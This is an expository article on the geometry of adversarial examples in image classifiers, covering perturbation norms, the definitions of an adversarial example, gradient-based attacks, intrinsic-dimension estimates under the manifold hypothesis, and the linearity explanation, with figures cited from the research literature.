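# Input space, output space and the geometry of adversarial examples

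## What are the input and output spaces of a learned model, and what is an adversarial example?

Adversarial examples are inputs to a machine-learning model that lie very close to ordinary inputs but receive a wrong output. In the standard case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, but returns a different label after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in neural networks and coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli still called its origins mysterious in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

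Many of the proposed explanations are geometric. In these explanations, the model is a function from an input space, often with thousands of dimensions, to an output space that usually has far fewer, and the cause lies in distances, directions and volumes. Judging them requires careful use of terms, because a few pairs of ideas sound alike but have very different properties.

### From pixels to a label

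A digital image is a list of numbers. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels each, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes, usually enter a network at 224 by 224 pixels with three channels each, or 150,528 numbers. Dividing every value by its maximum of 255 makes an image with D numbers a single point in the D-dimensional cube [0,1]^D. The all-black image is at one corner of the cube and the all-white image is at the opposite corner. Nearly all points in the cube look like television static, and photographs lie close to a much thinner set called the data manifold.

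The whole cube is the input space. A network accepts any point in it, static included, and has to return something.

In a classifier with K classes, the network first computes K real numbers called scores, one for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability as the label. Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, write the network as softmax applied to a score function. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same three values. Because the probabilities always sum to one, only K − 1 of them can vary freely.

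The output space depends on which stage of the model's computation is treated as the output. It can be all lists of K scores, all lists of K probabilities, or just the K labels. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, use the labels and define a classifier as a map from the cube to the numbers 1 to K. Scores and probabilities vary continuously as the input moves, but labels change abruptly.

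A regressor returns m real numbers instead of a label. A network that estimates a steering angle from a camera frame has m = 1, and one that locates an object in a room has m = 3. The output can also be large. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) treats colouring images as a regression task, and a network that takes one grey value per pixel and returns three colour values for each has three times as many outputs as inputs.

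### The same numbers, or the same label

Suppose a CIFAR-10 network labels a photograph "cat". The number of other inputs it treats the same way depends on whether "the same way" means with the same probabilities or only with the same label, and people often confuse the two.

For a single output number, a level set is the set of all inputs that produce a given value. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for a continuously differentiable function on D-dimensional space, a level set on which the gradient never vanishes is a surface of dimension D − 1. The gradient is the list of D slopes, one per input coordinate, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. The paper also shows that the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. The output is constant along any path inside the level set, so its rate of change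 along the path is zero. That rate is the inner product of the gradient with the direction of travel, so the gradient is perpendicular to every direction inside the surface.

Holding m outputs fixed gives m equations in D unknowns. Each independent equation removes one dimension, which leaves a set of dimension D − m. The equations are independent when the gradients of the m outputs are linearly independent, and this condition can fail. Many networks are piecewise linear, and if such a network is constant on one piece, every input in that piece has the same outputs, so the set of inputs with those outputs has all D dimensions. For a smooth function, or one made of finitely many linear pieces, the output values where the condition fails make up a negligible share of all possible values, though the set of inputs that produce them may not be negligible.

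A decision region, by contrast, is defined by inequalities. It contains all inputs with the same label, so an input is in the cat region if its cat score exceeds each of the nine other scores. These inequalities don't reduce the region's dimension. If "cat" has the highest score by some margin at a point, it also has the highest score in a small ball around that point, because the scores are continuous, and the ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions. An equation is needed only for the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score.

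For CIFAR-10 the count at generic points runs as follows.

| Inputs that share | Condition | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| the label "cat" | nine inequalities | 3,072 |
| a tie for first place between "cat" and "dog" | one equation | 3,071 |
| the exact probability of "cat" | one equation | 3,071 |
| all ten probabilities | nine independent equations | 3,063 |
| all ten scores | ten equations | 3,062 |

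Tron and colleagues build a D-by-D matrix at each input from the gradients of the log-probabilities. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by a direction u gives the average squared slope of the log-probabilities along u, which is zero whenever u is perpendicular to all K gradients. The K probabilities sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero and span at most K − 1 dimensions. At any CIFAR-10 image, then, at most nine independent directions change the probabilities to first order, matching the nine in the fourth row, and the other 3,063 or more have no first-order effect. For ImageNet, the limit is 999 directions out of 150,528. Grementieri and Fioresi proved the same bound earlier, in *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021), and call the directions with no first-order effect "noise directions".

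The nine directions vary from one input to the next, and "to first order" covers only very short steps, so moving farther in a straight line along a flat direction can still change the probabilities. More importantly for adversarial examples, a large set of inputs with identical outputs does not by itself mean that any of them is close to an input the model gets wrong. An adversarial change has to alter the output, so it has to leave the level set. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that typical attacks move largely along the gradient, at right angles to the directions that preserve the network's confidence.

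### How close is close?

Closeness needs a measure of distance. The l2 norm of a change is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any one coordinate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also considers a third measure, L0, which counts how many coordinates change. The experimenter picks a norm and a limit epsilon, called the perturbation budget, and allows every change whose norm is at most epsilon.

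Salvatore and colleagues use what they describe as the most common setting for CIFAR-10: the l-infinity norm with epsilon at 8/255. Every channel of every pixel may move by up to eight of the 255 steps on the brightness scale, about 3%. That is hard to see, but it happens in 3,072 coordinates at once, so the l2 length of the change can reach

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.43 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

Turning one black pixel white changes each of its three channels by 1, so the change has an l2 norm of √3, or about 1.73. That is about the same l2 norm as a barely visible change spread over the entire image. In the l-infinity norm, the flipped pixel has size 1, nearly 32 times the budget. The same change can therefore be small in one norm and large in another. The choice of norm also determines how far a perturbation within the budget can move a linear score, through the dual norm.

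The budget allows a length of at most 1.74, about a thirteenth of the typical distance between two points drawn at random from the 3,072-dimensional cube. Salvatore and colleagues give the expected squared distance between such points as 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 22.6. The same 8/255 per coordinate allows a length of 0.88 on MNIST and 12.2 on ImageNet, because the maximum length grows with the square root of D.

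None of these norms measures how similar two images look to people. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, but some coordinates at edges change by far more than 8/255. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges that lp distances, which include l2 and l-infinity, are a poor measure of perceptual similarity, but defends them as a simple place to start. That seems fair as long as people don't treat the budget as a definition of perceptual similarity.

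### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Everyone agrees that the perturbed input must be close to the original and that the model must do badly on it. What "badly" means is less settled. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the literature into three definitions. Write x for the original input, x′ for the perturbed one, h for the classifier and c for the true label. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

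- h(x′) ≠ h(x), a changed prediction;
- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), an entry into the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier really gets wrong;
- h(x′) ≠ c(x), a "corrupted instance", where the prediction differs from the true label of the original.

The three definitions coincide if the classifier labels the original correctly, so that h(x) = c(x), and the perturbation does not change the true label, so that c(x′) = c(x). All three then compare h(x′) with the same label. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) argues that both conditions roughly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice of definition hardly matters in practice.

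This is surely right for photographs at 8/255, but it can fail with bigger budgets. Balasubramanian and colleagues recount an attack on an MNIST classifier with a certificate proving that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. The attackers stayed within that limit but changed which digits people saw in the images, until the classifier agreed with human readers only 60% of the time. A stable prediction on such a changed digit is a success under the first and third definitions but an error under the error-region definition.

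Diochnos and colleagues also work out a toy problem in which the definitions give very different results. Inputs are strings of random bits, and the true label is a conjunction, meaning it is "true" when every bit on a certain list equals 1. Suppose the true list has two bits, and the algorithm learns a list of twenty that includes them. By their formula, changing the classifier's prediction takes ten bit flips on average, so the classifier looks very robust. But it nearly always predicts "false", so setting both bits on the true list to 1 usually causes an error, and this takes only about one flip on average. Such cases can arise in practice because FIND-S, a textbook algorithm for this problem, often produces lists that are far too long.

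If a classifier is perfect, meaning h equals c everywhere, it has no error region and no adversarial examples in the second sense, however large the budget. But it still has boundaries between classes, and pushing a 4 that is nearly a 9 across one is a successful attack under the other two definitions. Any theorem that adversarial examples must exist even for perfect classifiers therefore uses one of those two definitions.

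Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region version for theory, but experimenters mostly can't use it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that nobody has true labels for the perturbed inputs, so it compares the model's predictions on them with the labels of the original inputs. Salvatore and colleagues and Godfrey and colleagues do the same. Godfrey and colleagues, however, do not require the model to classify the original input correctly, so their success rates include ordinary test errors that occur without any perturbation.

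An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "ostrich". *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) remarks that both can be treated as the same problem with a longer or shorter list of acceptable labels. Geometrically, an untargeted attack has to reach the nearest decision region with a wrong label, and a targeted attack has to reach a specified one, which is never closer. If the classifier ever assigns the target label, some input with that label exists, so the difficulty is in finding one close to the original input.

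### Regressors need a tolerance

None of the three definitions applies directly to a regressor. A change to a classifier's input either crosses a decision boundary or doesn't, but a regressor's output varies continuously. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) points out that a good classifier should not respond at all to a small change in its input, whereas some response is expected in regression. For example, if every pixel in an image is brightened by 8/255, a model that estimates the image's average brightness should increase its estimate by 8/255, and it would be faulty if the estimate stayed the same.

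*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) notes that no formal definition of an attack on a regressor exists, and uses whichever input within the budget shifts the output furthest. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* also maximises the shift. But a maximum always exists, even for a good model, so this criterion ranks perturbations but doesn't determine whether any of them is adversarial. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) adds a way to decide this by setting a minimum deviation, theta, that the output must exceed.

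Setting a tolerance, theta, on the change in output restores a boundary. With one output, the inputs on which the prediction stays within theta of its original value form a region with all D dimensions, enclosed by two level sets of dimension D − 1. The geometry of classifiers then applies again, except that someone has to choose theta. The input space doesn't determine that choice, since two degrees of steering error might be harmless in a car park and fatal on a motorway. These works also compare the new output with the old one, so they use a form of the changed-prediction definition. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* explains that the true output is generally unknown, so it assumes that the model was approximately right to begin with.

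### The first discovery

Diochnos and colleagues trace the study of attacks on classifiers back to at least 2005. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that surprisingly small changes to an image could fool networks that otherwise performed very well. In their targeted attack, they chose a wrong label and looked for the change with the smallest l2 length that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss with respect to the wrong label, which falls as that label becomes more probable. They then searched over the weight to find an approximate minimum.

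"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding adversarial examples for every sample tested. The networks included several small ones for MNIST, AlexNet (the best-known ImageNet network of the time) and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. The paper shows assorted photographs that AlexNet labels "ostrich" after changes the eye can barely detect. Across 64 such examples, the average root-mean-square distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two steps on the 255-step scale.

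One MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each classified all of its training images correctly and misclassified 1.64% of the test images. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on those images, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. So every training image had misclassified inputs close to it, but in directions that random noise rarely takes.

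Simple models were no more robust. A change of only 0.062 was enough to make a linear classifier with no hidden layers misclassify inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) later emphasized this result because many people had thought adversarial examples were a defect of deep networks.

The examples also carried over from one network to another, which Szegedy and colleagues took as evidence against overfitting to a particular model. The results are more mixed than their summary suggests. Across different MNIST models, between 2% and 87% of the adversarial examples made for one model caused errors in another. For two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of the data, the error rate in one direction was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of a similar size. It rose to 43% only when they enlarged the changes to size 0.1, compared with 2.7% for equally large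 noise.

Szegedy and colleagues did not claim to know what causes adversarial examples, but suggested that they might be extremely rare yet densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near every test image but almost never turns up in a test set. The comparison can't be literal, because wherever a wrong class has the highest score by a margin, it also has the highest score throughout a ball around that point. Misclassified inputs therefore fill D-dimensional regions, however thin. They did not explain why a network that does so well on test images has such regions right beside them.

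### Searching with gradients, and what a failed search means

Later attacks replaced the slow optimisation with much simpler methods. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each of the D pixel values would make the correct label less probable, and how fast. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving every coordinate by the full epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps, moving the input back to the nearest point within the budget after each one. Balasubramanian and colleagues explain that the random start helps when the gradient at the original image is uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. A targeted attack uses the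 same procedure to lower the loss with respect to the desired wrong label.

A classifier's robust accuracy should be the share of test images for which *every* input within the budget gets the correct label. Checking every input is impossible in practice. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which gives up to 17^3,072 inputs per image, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Experimenters therefore run the strongest attacks they have and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues use AutoAttack, a set of attacks that also determines the rankings on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

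A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search was poor, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary test images has a robust accuracy of 0%. That figure is exact because accuracy can't go any lower, whereas a stronger attack could still reduce a score of 70%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* shows that defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, offered little protection against new attacks, although it had withstood those known at the time.

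## How many of the input dimensions do real data use?

The 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph don't vary independently. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and much of the difference between two photographs of the same cat comes from a few causes, such as its pose and the lighting. According to the manifold hypothesis, which generalises this observation, real data lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Several explanations of adversarial examples depend on this hypothesis, because they attribute these examples to directions that lead away from the set.

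### Tangent and normal directions

A manifold of dimension k is a set that looks like flat k-dimensional space when magnified enough around any of its points. A simple example is a curve in three-dimensional space, such as a coiled wire with no thickness in a room. The room has D = 3 dimensions, but one number, the distance along the wire from one end, is enough to locate any point on the wire. The wire's intrinsic dimension k is therefore 1, and its codimension, D − k, is 2.

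At each point on the wire, the tangent space is the line of directions that run along the wire, and the normal space is the plane of directions perpendicular to it. In general, the tangent space has k dimensions and the normal space has D − k. If the wire bends like a circle of radius 1, a step of length 0.1 in a tangent direction ends about 0.005 from the wire, while the same step in a normal direction ends 0.1 away.

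Slightly changing a photograph's exposure is roughly a step in a tangent direction, because the result is another plausible photograph. Adding faint static is mostly a step in normal directions. The data determine which directions are tangent and which are normal, but the nine or fewer directions that change a CIFAR-10 network's probabilities to first order depend on the network and need not be tangent to the data.

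Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, recount two standard arguments for the hypothesis. The first is that every natural image has close neighbours that are also natural images, reached by adjusting things like contrast and brightness. The second is that random pixel values almost never form a meaningful picture. This shows that natural images fill a tiny share of the cube's volume, but not that they span few dimensions, because a small ball that extends in all 3,072 dimensions also fills a tiny share. Neither argument gives the value of k, which has to be measured.

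### The participation ratio

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a cloud of data points spreads out in. It uses the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix has D eigenvalues, λ1 to λD, and each one is the variance of the data along one of D perpendicular axes. The formula is

PR = (λ1 + … + λD)² / (λ1² + … + λD²).

Suppose some four-dimensional data have eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0. The square of their sum is 36 and the sum of their squares is 18, so the ratio is 2. The data vary in three directions, but most of the variance is in one of them. Four equal eigenvalues would give a ratio of 4, and a single non-zero eigenvalue would give 1.

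The participation ratio is easy to compute, but it measures only how variance is spread across straight axes. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but they vary equally along two axes, so their ratio is 2. A long, narrow sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but if its variances are 100 and 1, its ratio is 101²/10,001, or about 1.02. The participation ratio can therefore be higher or lower than k.

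### The two-nearest-neighbour method

In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) estimate dimension locally, so their method can handle curved sets. For each data point, they measure the distance r1 to its nearest neighbour and r2 to its second-nearest, and use only the ratio r2/r1.

The ratio depends on dimension because volume does. Suppose the data are equally dense throughout the ball of radius r2 around a point. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. In k dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by a factor μ divides its volume by μ^k. The chance that the nearest neighbour lies within the smaller ball, which makes r2/r1 larger than μ, is therefore

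P(r2/r1 > μ) = μ^(−k).

For half of the points on a curve, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest. On a surface, this is true of a quarter of the points, and in 20 dimensions, of about one in a million. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its edge, so the two neighbours are almost equally far away.

Taking logarithms gives −log P = k log μ, a straight line through the origin with slope k. To estimate k, one sorts the N ratios from smallest to largest, estimates P for the i-th as 1 − i/N, plots −log P against log μ, and fits a line through the origin. The density of the data doesn't affect the ratios, because crowding shrinks both distances by the same factor. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the method gave an estimate of 2.01. Outliers can ruin the fit, though. For a 20-dimensional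 dataset with many extreme values, the estimate rose from 6.05 to 22.16 when Facco and colleagues discarded the largest 10% of the ratios.

The weak point is the assumption that density is constant out to the second neighbour, which requires neighbours to be close. If N points fill a k-dimensional cube, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks as N^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2^k times as many points, which is four times as many on a surface but about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. With too few points, the ball that reaches the second neighbour is about as wide as the whole dataset and extends past its edges, where there are no data. Enlarging such a ball adds fewer points than the k-dimensional formula predicts, so the estimated dimension is too low.

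Facco and colleagues instead report overestimates for cubes and bell-shaped clouds with sharp boundaries, but they tested only up to 20 dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, find that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Pope and colleagues added 2,560-dimensional random noise to CIFAR-10, which guaranteed a true dimension at least that high, but got estimates between 136 and 197.

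### Measured values for images

Pope and colleagues used a maximum-likelihood estimator that averages the logarithms of distance ratios over 3 to 20 neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the two-neighbour method (2NN) is a special case of this estimator. Salvatore and colleagues measured single classes of natural images with both the participation ratio and 2NN. LSUN, in the table below, is a collection of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

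| Images | D | Method | Estimated dimension | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | maximum likelihood | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | maximum likelihood | 13–26 | Pope and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 3,072 | participation ratio | about 10 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 3,072 | 2NN | about 20–24 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| LSUN, one class | 150,528 | participation ratio | about 20 | Salvatore and colleagues |
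| LSUN, one class | 150,528 | 2NN | about 45 | Salvatore and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | maximum likelihood | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues |
| ImageNet, one class | 150,528 | participation ratio | about 20 | Salvatore and colleagues |

Taken at face value, ImageNet photographs use fewer than one in 3,000 of their dimensions, and CIFAR-10 has a codimension of over 3,000.

I wouldn't take the individual numbers at face value. A test by Pope and colleagues gives reason to doubt them, although Salvatore and colleagues consider their samples of natural images large enough for reliable estimates. Pope and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. Its pictures can't have more than 128 intrinsic dimensions, and holding some of the inputs fixed lowers the limit. With ten free inputs, estimates for pictures of basenji dogs came out near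 10, as they should. But with 10,000 pictures, the estimates for 64 and 128 free inputs were practically the same, between 20 and 32. An estimate in that range could therefore come from data with a far higher dimension. ImageNet has over a million images, but that probably helps little, because in 64 dimensions a hundred times as many points brings neighbours only about 7% closer.

Schulte and Rügamer also argue from theory that dimension estimates must reflect something other than dimension, at least in a network's early layers. Experimenters regularly find that the estimated dimension rises there. But the layers of most neural networks stretch distances by at most some fixed factor, and such functions can't raise the dimension of the data passing through them.

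The estimate also depends heavily on the method. On CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues got estimates from 7 to 96 with four different methods. Their 2NN estimate for the whole dataset was 11, about half of what Salvatore and colleagues found for single classes with the same method.

Another way to estimate k uses diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Close to the manifold, the model's correction to a noisy image points straight back towards the manifold, in a normal direction. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) therefore collects the corrections for many slightly noisy copies of an image and counts the independent directions among them. This count gives the codimension, and subtracting it from D gives k. With this approach, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) finds between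 66 and 120 dimensions for the ten MNIST digits. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and calls the older maximum-likelihood figures severe underestimates.

Estimates of k for MNIST range from 7 to 152. Even the highest leaves 632 of the 784 dimensions as normal directions, and an estimate of 96 for CIFAR-10 leaves 2,976 of 3,072. These estimates support arguments that only need most directions to be normal fairly well, but they vary too much to support arguments that need the actual value of k.

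There is also indirect evidence that low dimension affects learning. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell generated pictures of basenjis from generated pictures of beagles. When they raised the number of free generator inputs from 16 to 128, the networks needed more training pictures to reach a given accuracy. Enlarging the pictures from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256 pixels, with the generator inputs unchanged, made little or no difference.

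### One manifold or several?

A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems unlikely for images, since a handwritten 1 can vary in fewer ways than an 8. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that images lie on several separate manifolds with different dimensions, roughly one per class. One can probably morph any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but morphing a 2 into an 8 probably produces shapes in between that are neither.

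Brown and colleagues tested whether the pieces are separate using generators that apply a continuous function to random noise. A continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set, so if the pieces are separate, a single generator has to produce some images that lie between them. They compared a single generator with a set of generators, one per class, trained with the same total computation. They scored both by FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones. On MNIST, using one generator per class improved FID from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the images at random worsened it to 23.7. On CIFAR-10, using one per class improved FID from 146.7 to 133.3. FID got much worse on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, which they attributed to having too few images per class.

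This is suggestive, but drawing one kind of digit may simply be easier than drawing ten, whether or not there are gaps between them. The random split doesn't rule that out, because each random group still contains every digit. The evidence for varying dimension is more direct. Estimates differed widely between classes in five of the six datasets, all except SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may share a piece, and that dimension may also vary within a piece. Intrinsic dimension and codimension therefore depend on the location in input space, and a single figure for a dataset is a kind of average.

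### Noise has every dimension

Camera noise is a more basic problem, because it makes two photographs of the same motionless scene differ slightly in nearly every pixel. These differences are largely independent from pixel to pixel, so at the scale of the noise the data vary in all D directions and the codimension is zero.

Facco and colleagues show how noise can raise an estimate of dimension. They scattered 50,000 points over a flat plane and added a tiny amount of noise in 20 other directions. When they ran the 2NN method on random subsets of about 1,000 points, the distances between neighbours were much larger than the noise, and the estimate was 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so the noise affected the distances between them and the estimate rose. They recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 handwritten 2s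 from MNIST, it stayed at about 13.4 for samples of 300 to 500 images. Using all the images would have given a higher estimate, which they attribute to noise.

The inputs of language models seem to fail even the weaker test of lying on a manifold with some thickness. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each one as a point in a space with up to thousands of dimensions. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, count how many other tokens lie within a given radius of each token. On a manifold without much curvature, this count grows as a fixed power of the radius, and that power is the manifold's dimension. Thickness would make the power higher at small radii than at large ones, so they also test a looser hypothesis that allows the power to fall as the radius grows, but never to rise.

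Robinson and colleagues examined four open models, GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B. All four had tokens that violated the manifold hypothesis, and all but Pythia6.9B also had tokens that violated the looser hypothesis. They acknowledge that high curvature could also produce these results. Each model also learned its tokens' positions in training, so the finding doesn't carry over to photographs. But it means nobody can assume a data manifold for language models just because the idea works tolerably for images.

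### Off the manifold at what scale?

Mathematicians usually define dimension by how the amount of data within a radius changes in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. For stored photographs, this definition gives a useless answer of zero, because pixel values come in 256 steps and so there are finitely many possible images, each isolated from the others. Without the rounding, sensor noise would push the answer up to D. The measured dimension is low only at intermediate distances, larger than the noise and smaller than the differences between unrelated photographs.

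"Off the manifold" therefore has a meaning only at a stated scale. Suppose the camera noise in a CIFAR-10 image has a standard deviation of one brightness step, or 1/255, in each coordinate. Its typical length is √3,072/255, or about 0.22. An adversarial change that uses the full budget of 8/255 in every coordinate has length 1.74, eight times that of the noise. If it points in directions normal to the manifold, it can reasonably be said to leave the manifold. With a grainy camera whose noise is eight steps, the same change would be no longer than the noise, and its length alone wouldn't be enough to call it off the manifold.

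Nearest-neighbour methods estimate dimension at the scale of the distance between neighbouring images in the dataset, which is unrelated to the attacker's budget. If neighbouring photographs are much farther apart than the budget of 1.74, an estimate of 20 dimensions describes how the data vary over those longer distances and may not hold within the small region an attacker can search.

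## Why do many tiny changes add up to a large one?

An attacker who can change each number in a CIFAR-10 photograph by at most 8/255 of its range can still change all 3,072 numbers at once and choose the direction of each change. If a model's output responds slightly to every number, the attacker can choose the directions so that the small effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, uses this idea to explain adversarial examples. It argues that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

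The argument starts with a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each of the D input coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score by w·η. If no coordinate may change by more than epsilon, the largest increase comes from raising every coordinate with a positive weight by epsilon and lowering every coordinate with a negative weight by epsilon. Each coordinate then contributes epsilon times the size of its weight, and the total is

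epsilon × (|w1| + … + |wD|) = epsilon × ‖w‖1,

where ‖w‖1 is the l1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values.

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. Each one has a mean of zero and a variance of epsilon² times wi², and the variances add up, so the typical change in the score is

epsilon × √(w1² + … + wD²) = epsilon × ‖w‖2.

Suppose every weight has size 1/√D. The l2 norm of the weights is then 1 and the l1 norm is √D. With epsilon at 8/255, the score moves by these amounts:

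| Input | D | Random signs | Chosen signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.03 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.03 | 12.2 |

Whether 1.74 is a large change depends on how much the score varies from one image to another. If the pixels were independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would also have a standard deviation of 0.25, and a shift of 1.74 would be about seven standard deviations. But real pixels are correlated, and training aligns the weights with the differences between classes. Both usually make scores vary more, so we can't tell from the table alone whether 1.74 is large.

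In 784 dimensions, choosing the sign of each pixel's change can make the overall change up to 28 times as effective as picking the signs at random. This explains why random noise did so much less damage than adversarial changes in the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues.

### The dual norm

The l1 norm appears in this calculation because the budget limits the l-infinity norm. If the budget limits another norm, the largest change in a linear score is epsilon times the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is the largest value of w·u over all changes u of size at most 1 in the budget's norm. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the l1 norm is the l-infinity norm. In general, the lp and lq norms are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1.

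For example, suppose the three weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the norm of the change can be at most 0.1. Under the l-infinity norm, the attacker changes the coordinates by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, which raises the score by 0.35. Under the l2 norm, the best change points in the same direction as the weight vector and raises the score by about 0.23. Under the l1 norm, which limits the total size of the changes, the attacker should change only the coordinate with the largest weight, which raises the score by 0.2.

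The dual norm also gives the distance to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier that switches labels where w·x + b = 0, Godfrey and colleagues prove that the smallest change that reaches the boundary has size

|w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

Doubling w and b doesn't affect this distance, because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator. A large dual norm is therefore dangerous only when it is large relative to the scores that the same weights produce.

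### How linear are neural networks?

In a network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. For a small enough perturbation, the loss changes by roughly the inner product of this gradient and the perturbation. If each input coordinate can change by at most epsilon, the largest possible increase in the loss is therefore about epsilon times the l1 norm of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method makes the change that would increase the loss most if the network were linear.

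On a linear model, the method finds the strongest possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%. A budget of 0.25 is much larger than 8/255, but they defend it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

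The same single step also worked on networks. A maxout network, whose units each return the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, with the images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5. A radial basis function network, which is confident only near particular stored points, misclassified 55.4% of perturbed MNIST digits, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%.

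Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's scores for one image as they moved it along the sign direction. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving wrong labels over a wide range of step sizes. This fits poorly with the earlier suggestion that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers. It also suggests why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another, since any perturbation with a large enough component along the second model's gradient should fool that model too. When a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both misclassified an example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network.

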